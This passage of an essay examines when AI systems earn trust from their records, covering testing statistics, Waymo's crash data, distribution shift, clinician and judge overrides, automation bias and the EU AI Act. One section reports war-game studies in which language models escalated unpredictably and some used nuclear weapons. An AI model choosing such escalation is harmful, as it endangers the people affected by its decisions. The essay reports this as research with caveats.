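Testing could take years even for road deaths, which are relatively common. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

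That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars did cause deaths, but 20% less often than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles of driving would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as the evidence came in.

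### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since passed the 161 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. The reduction varied by type of crash.

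| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The smallest of these reductions is for rear-end crashes. In some of them another driver presumably hit the Waymo from behind, which the car can do little to prevent, but Waymo counts all crashes together and doesn't publish who was at fault.

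Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on the same kinds of road in the same counties, including drunk and exhausted drivers. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, uses a similar method. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Even without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%.

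Outside researchers have found much the same. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the cars had driven few miles there. The analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage both came from Waymo. Other driverless car companies don't publish their mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate.

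For serious injuries and deaths combined, Waymo's figures imply three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An estimate based on only three crashes is imprecise, but even nine would be a large improvement.

The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. (The comparison is rough, since that rate includes freeways and every kind of vehicle.) Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the 95% standard, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it does not report them separately.

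With numbers this small, a single crash can change the result. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a San Francisco crash in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing someone in one car and pushing that car into an empty Waymo. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports a death in Dallas in August in which another car also struck the victim first. An analysis that counts all fatal crashes includes such cases, even though a Waymo stopped at a red light could have done little to avoid the crash.

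The San Francisco crash was one of three used to claim that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional drivers. Nessen (2026) reports in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared those three crashes with 16 involving the city's taxis and ride-hail cars. They estimated that Waymo's rate of serious crashes per mile was 1.5 times as high, but later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. Even with perfect data, a count of three would have been compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to more than 4.

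The researchers still chose a good comparison group. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that cities should compare robotaxis with the professional drivers they would mostly replace, who may well be safer than average. Waymo responds that no public data cover professional drivers' crashes and mileage well enough. So Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the city streets where it operates. It doesn't yet show that the cars kill fewer people, or that they are safer than a sober professional.

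This is the strongest example so far of an AI system earning trust through its record, and several features of driving made it possible. Crashes are sudden and visible, so bad outcomes are known right away. Minor and moderate injuries are frequent enough to count, and they give some indication of the risk of death. American law requires companies to report crashes, and police records supply a human rate for comparison. The company could begin with a person behind the wheel and expand one city at a time. Driving also largely avoids the problem of selective labels, since a crash is visible whatever the car does.

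### When the cases change

The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the test cases. A difference between the two is called *distribution shift*. Suppose a system has a failure rate below 1% on patients like those in its test, but 10% of the patients at a new hospital are of a kind the test didn't include. Its failure rate on them is unknown and could be 100%, so the only safe bound on the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. More testing on the familiar patients could lower that bound by at most 0.9 percentage points.

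A widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did far worse in a new hospital than the figures from its developer, the medical records company Epic, suggested. In "External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the stay with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers examined, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

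Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap, because the two sides also defined sepsis and its onset differently. Either cause has the same effect on a hospital buying the tool. The hospital can check for such a gap by running the model on its own past records before any doctor sees an alert.

Language models have a similar weakness when the form of a question changes. In "Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 9 percentage points for the best reasoning model and 38 for the worst performer. The change may make the questions harder for people too, and the models tested are now old. But in a clinic, a model wouldn't be given four diagnoses that include the right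 one, so a score that depends on having such a list overstates how well the model would do there.

### When the system changes

An update can make old evidence out of date even if the cases stay the same. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because dividing them by version would leave too few to analyse. Most of the miles are recent, and the pooled figures are good evidence about the company's engineering in general, but weaker evidence about a newly released version.

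Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. Waymo says that it drives millions of miles a week, so that might take a month or two. Showing that the new version was no worse than the national death rate would again take 275 million miles without a death, about as many as all of Waymo's versions together had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

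Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that an update can also fail to do what its developer believes it does. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 times when Waymos passed such buses, once while a pupil was crossing the street. The company said that by mid-November 2025 it had installed a software fix in all the affected cars. Federal regulators said most of the violations happened after that, and in November 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

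Remote human support was also a weak point. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and its system prompted a remote employee to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. A car can break a rule that protects children many times before its crash record shows any effect.

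### Decisions with almost no record

Waymo has injuries to count, but a system that warns of nuclear attack has no real attacks to learn from. Its record contains only false alarms and days without an alarm.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellites. The designers had evidently not tested the system under those conditions.

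Even a very good detector would not have settled whether an alarm was real, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is only about 0.1%. If the chance of an attack rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, that probability becomes roughly 50%. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate, but the chance of an attack is a judgment about politics that no test can supply.

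People often cite Petrov's decision as an argument for keeping humans in charge, but it is only one case. He was right, and nobody knows how many of his colleagues would have done the same.

Researchers have used simulations to study how language models would behave in a crisis. In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models this way. All five tended to escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's "AI Arms and Influence" (2026) used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of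 the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The 95% comes from a game and is not an estimate of what these models would do in a real crisis. The list of possible actions included nuclear weapons, the deadlines gave a losing side a reason to gamble, and a model may act differently when it recognizes that it is playing a game. Human players are also more willing to use imaginary weapons than leaders are to use real ones. "Human vs. Machine" (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with several language models in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices but differed significantly on particular actions.

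Simulations are better at revealing faults than at measuring how often they would occur. Payne's deadline effect would worry anyone planning to use such a model for nuclear warning, where decisions take minutes. But if another model completed a thousand games without a failure, the rule of three would put an upper bound on its failure rate only in games like those.

### The standard for people

Defenders of AI systems can object that nobody tests people to this standard. A driving test lasts less than an hour, and no medical student treats 3,000 patients without error before qualifying. If an AI system needs as many error-free trials as the rule of three requires before we trust it, new doctors seem to need them too.

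A system shouldn't have to be nearly perfect if the people it would replace are not. Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

But a short driving test is informative because millions of people have passed similar tests and then driven for decades, so insurers can predict quite accurately how the next group will do. An AI system that passes the same test isn't part of that group, and it may fail in ways that no human would and that the test wasn't designed to detect. A junior doctor also keeps training after her exams, working for years under people who can correct her. And a flaw in a widely used model affects far more patients than one doctor's dangerous blind spot. A hospital can therefore reasonably ask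 for more evidence about one model than about one doctor, though not for more than it could ever collect.

### What can replace a failure record

Staged use limits the harm a system can do while the evidence accumulates. A hospital can first run the system silently alongside its doctors, then show them its recommendations, and later let it settle a small class of low-risk cases. The rule of three gives a way to choose the size of each stage. If the system has handled n cases without a failure, and the next stage has r × n cases of the same kind, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most about

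r × n × 3/n = 3r

at 95% confidence. Doubling the total means r = 1 and an upper bound of three expected failures. A tenfold expansion in one step could mean 30. If a failure is a delayed appointment, a hospital can accept either. If a failure is a death, it may not accept even three, and for nuclear warning there is no small first stage.

Monitoring has to continue after the system is in use, because patients and software both change. It works only if somebody would notice a failure. In Austin, the school district documented Waymo's cars passing its buses, which the company's crash statistics did not show. A hospital could catch failures that its own statistics miss by phoning a random sample of discharged patients, and it should decide in advance how many bad outcomes would make it withdraw the system. After an update, the system should return to an earlier stage, at least briefly.

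When failures are too rare to count, engineers use a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They break this claim into smaller ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, and give evidence for each. Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to argue that a new version is safe enough to release. As evidence on deaths, Waymo cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but human drivers had caused every crash in the set, so the study could not include crashes that only a machine would cause.

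In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, a co-author of a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study writes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people could justify beforehand. Suppose an admission system either has a flaw that makes it fail in one case in 100 or never fails at all. After 300 cases without a failure, a doctor who initially gave the flaw a 50% probability should still give it 4.7%. If the evidence before release had justified starting at 10%, the doctor should now be at 0.5%.

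One weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and said that a careful one would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years.

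## Whether human oversight closes the gap

A safety case for an AI system can depend on a person catching the failures that testing missed. The fifth premise of the argument for trust is that the people and institutions around a system turn its performance into better outcomes. Many plans for using AI in high-stakes decisions therefore put a doctor, judge or official between the system's output and the person it affects. Their review works only if they can tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones. The Waymo employee who could have prevented a violation instead caused one by wrongly telling a waiting car that the school bus's signals were off.

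### Too much reliance and too little

Lee and See trace both over-reliance and under-reliance to trust that doesn't match what the automation can do. Even trust that is right on average can be too crude to guide decisions. They use the term *resolution* for how finely someone's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A physician whose trust has poor resolution relies on a tool about equally whether it is right 70% or 95% of the time. Trust should also change as the tool does, falling after an update that makes it worse.

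Experiments seem to disagree about which mistake people tend to make. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, using facts from the students' applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make the same kind of forecast and saw its error each time. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

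Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

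so someone who guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 74 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.4. People gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave it less weight than the lay participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of results are consistent. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not watched the model also chose to rely on it. People seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see it fail, and then they lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. They also cling to their own opinions, especially if they consider themselves experts. The same doctors may therefore follow a new tool too readily and then ignore it after one notorious failure.

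Dietvorst and his co-authors later reported a partial remedy in "Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. Giving people a limited right to override a good system can therefore make them more likely to use it, whether or not their overrides improve the results.

### When a second look helps

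A simple model shows when review improves accuracy. Suppose a system errs at rate e. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct answers, which makes them wrong. The change in accuracy is

gain = ec − (1 − e)f

Human review can make a system's decisions less accurate. If a system errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors but overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct answers removes 200 errors and adds 285, so accuracy falls by 0.85 percentage points. With the same rates of correcting and overturning, the reviewer would improve accuracy only if the system erred in more than about 7% of cases.

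| System's error rate | Change in accuracy from review (c = 40%, f = 3%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | +5.60 points |
| 10% | +1.30 points |
| 5% | −0.85 points |
| 1% | −2.57 points |

Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces by overturning right answers. If the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

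Rare errors are also harder to spot. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves and its errors become rarer.

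The formula gives equal weight to the errors a reviewer corrects and the errors she introduces, though they may not do equal harm. In the example, review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are on average at least about 1.4 times as harmful as those she introduces. A doctor who sometimes orders an unnecessary scan but catches missed strokes would easily meet this threshold.

### Doctors given faulty advice

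*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, lowers c. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, other resources, or both. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

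Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the difference on the three faulty cases must have been about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of participants in both groups did so.

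The trial had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely would also have done worse than colleagues who got correct answers from it.

An earlier experiment with mammograms is more telling because accuracy fell so much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build their confidence in the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

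| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even inexperienced radiologists would probably rate more than one in five mammograms correctly on their own, so the wrong suggestions must have misled many of them. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. A real product that was wrong this often might lose radiologists' trust over time, as Dietvorst's model did.

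Doctors may be less impressionable at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers had not planted any errors, so the result doesn't show that the doctors would have caught one.

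### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence on combining people with AI. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

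People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The optimizer's curse makes the comparison with the better of the two slightly too strict, but it probably doesn't explain this pattern.

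Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which participants saw an AI prediction before they answered. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's error rate (e) was 27% both times, so the difference lies in how often people corrected its errors (c) and overturned its correct answers (f). To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. The review readers introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

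Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But the results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate current models. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they had to choose between fixed options, as they do in most high-stakes decisions.

Trials with doctors and language models are consistent with this pattern, though their results vary. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 improves doctors' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for the 25 or so doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored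 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors with access to it missed most of the available improvement.

A later trial by many of the same researchers, "GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks" (2025), covered treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. There were 46 doctors in each group. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way. It is therefore unclear whether the doctors improved on the model's answers.

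In September 2026, researchers reported the results of ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product that had received the European Union's CE mark as diagnostic software. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes how 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three difficult cases with or without the software. Those with the software listed the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those using their usual resources. Doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

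The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time. We would expect the doctors to match that score if most of them copied its answer, and the researchers did find signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. But the software was no more accurate than the doctors' usual resources, so even perfect use of its first answer couldn't have improved their accuracy much. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that before consulting anything, doctors in the software group scored 22.2% and those in the other group scored 23.3%, so both kinds of help improved accuracy by about the same amount.

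Saving nearly two minutes per case is a benefit if accuracy stays the same, but doctors may stop looking for further evidence. With the software, their average confidence in their diagnoses was 57%, although only a third of the diagnoses were right. The trial has not yet been peer reviewed, and it used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could have changed the result.

In another rheumatology trial, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that medical students with a language model were more accurate than either students with conventional resources or the model alone. They also spent much longer on each case than the other students did (505 seconds compared with 287). The extra time may mean they checked the model's suggestions instead of just adopting them, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

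### Judges who override the algorithm

In bail cases, it is difficult to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated whether the overrides were right in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score based on points for facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

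To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the records of more lenient judges. They could do this because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random.

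Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions.

These figures depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The researchers got results similar to the original figures when they used other estimation methods, and when they looked separately at missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes.

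The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they seem to have made better use of other facts. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic factors such as race, than the less accurate judges did. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds and experience.

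The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The less accurate judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, as the New York judges had, but the best judges did better. The best judges' departures from their usual practice must therefore have reflected useful information.

A ban on overrides would have improved most of these judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges. A court could instead give more freedom to judges whose overrides have a good record, but it would need a lot of data to identify them. The judges in this study had about 600 cases each on average, whereas a hospital doctor may overrule a particular tool only a few times a year.

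### Worse at predicting, better at knowing the purpose

Overrides in bail cases are relatively easy to evaluate because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. They are harder to evaluate in a hospital, where a doctor may predict less accurately than the system but better understand what the decision is meant to achieve.

In the emergency department example, the system's stated objective counted only missed illness, so it recommended admitting the woman with a 4% risk. A physician who sends this patient home loses 0.4 units on the stated objective but gains 0.6 on the intended one. A study that used the stated objective would count the override as overturning a correct answer, which would raise f and make the physician look like a bad reviewer. Studies therefore need to measure e, c and f against the intended objective.

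The same physician might also send home a patient with a 30% risk because he looks well to her. This loses 2 units on the intended objective. She uses her power to overrule the system both to correct its objective and to second-guess its predictions. If the hospital takes that power away, the system's omissions go uncorrected, but if the power is unlimited, her weaker predictions replace the system's better ones.

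A human reviewer can also misunderstand what a decision is meant to achieve. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) considers employment offices where an algorithm recommends which job seekers should receive training and a caseworker makes the final decision. Suppose the agency wants to encourage people in a disadvantaged group to improve their qualifications. A caseworker who doesn't know this might give the places to the people most likely to find a job quickly, which could defeat the policy even if she predicted everyone's prospects perfectly.

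Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that an agency can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores what caseworkers will do with the recommendations, even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction of them. They conclude that agencies should explain their aims to reviewers and define their role clearly. That role also depends on what reviewers have the authority to consider. A doctor who considers a patient's fear of being alone is filling a gap in the algorithm's objective, while a judge who gives weight to race is pursuing an aim that the law forbids.

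Hospitals could learn more from overrides by asking for the reason each time. If the physician writes "the risk is lower than the system's estimate", the hospital can later compare her estimates with what happened to similar patients. If she writes "the patient would rather be at home", the hospital can't use outcome data to show she is wrong, but it would learn from a pattern of such notes what its stated objective leaves out.

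### Dividing the work

The simplest way to use a reviewer's knowledge while limiting her mistakes is to send her fewer cases. Suppose the system with a 5% error rate can identify a tenth of its cases as uncertain, and it errs in 30% of those. Its error rate on the rest must be about 2.2%. If the reviewer with c = 40% and f = 3% sees only the uncertain tenth, overall accuracy rises by 0.99 percentage points, instead of falling by 0.85 when she reviews everything. This works only if the system's confidence separates likely errors from the rest, and for many of the language-model agents in the Princeton study, it did so poorly.

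It may be better to ask doctors about the cases where they have something to add, which are not always the ones where the algorithm is least certain. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors admitted 86% of them, though only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or had to come back after being sent home. A standard risk score could match the doctors on average.

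The researchers sorted patients into seven groups so that a class of simple algorithms could not tell patients in the same group apart. If doctors could still tell sicker from healthier patients within a group, they must have been using information those algorithms missed. Doctors could do this in several groups, and their judgment added the most in one of them. Using their judgment for every patient did not significantly improve the predictions, so the researchers simulated policies that used it only for some groups.

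| Policy | Sick patients admitted | Other patients admitted | Decisions made without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | 99.7% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Doctors decide all but the highest-risk group | 99.7% | 77.0% | 7.6% |
| Doctors decide only one group | 97.4% | 53.6% | 86% |

Out of 1,000 such patients, the last policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more people who needed care. It is better only if a missed case is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Alur and colleagues warn that this policy may be inappropriate in practice, because guidelines call for catching at least 99% of sick patients. They also tested the policies on only 724 patients, so a few cases could change the result. The policy in the middle row saves little work but doesn't reduce accuracy, since doctors admitted everyone in the highest-risk group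 anyway.

Another approach leaves every case with the doctor but directs her attention to AI recommendations that may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. They received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can easily spot errors that researchers plant but often make the same mistakes that a model makes on its own.

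A system can also point out facts without recommending a decision. Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this in "Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making" (2022), where 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, participants called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. People may also be slower to act on a correct flag, so this design may reduce the benefit of an accurate system as well as the harm from a faulty one.

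The system could report the risk that the old woman in the emergency department has a serious hidden cause, and list the findings behind its estimate. The physician would then ask how much she minds a hospital stay and set the threshold for admission accordingly.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit, courts and emergency triage. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article uses that term but does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.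 For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that European safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

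Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it sets no standard for how well they do it. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to question AI output and many still followed bad advice. A hospital could comply with the article by using a reviewer who corrects 40% of a system's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers. If the system errs 5% of the time, it would be more accurate without her. To measure its reviewers' accuracy, the hospital could mix old cases with known outcomes into their work, some with the right recommendation and some with a wrong one. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the luggage scans that screeners check.

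## When to hand a decision over

Suppose all five premises hold for a hospital's admission system, including the third, that failures are limited enough for the stakes. We can work out how limited they must be by comparing expected losses. Whether people should then hand the decision over depends on whether anything besides outcomes matters. England's attempt to grade students by formula in 2020 suggests that something does.

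### The break-even point

In this invented example, people get 6% of cases wrong and a system gets 2% wrong. An ordinary error costs 1 unit on the intended objective. The system can also fail in a way that people don't, at a cost of 1,000 units, and does so with probability q in each decision. The expected loss per decision is 0.06 if people decide and 0.02 + 1,000q if the system does, so delegation is better when

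q < (0.06 − 0.02) / 1,000 = 1/25,000

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a type of failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 25,000 cases would take about 75,000 cases without one. A department with 20,000 patients a year would need almost four years to see that many.

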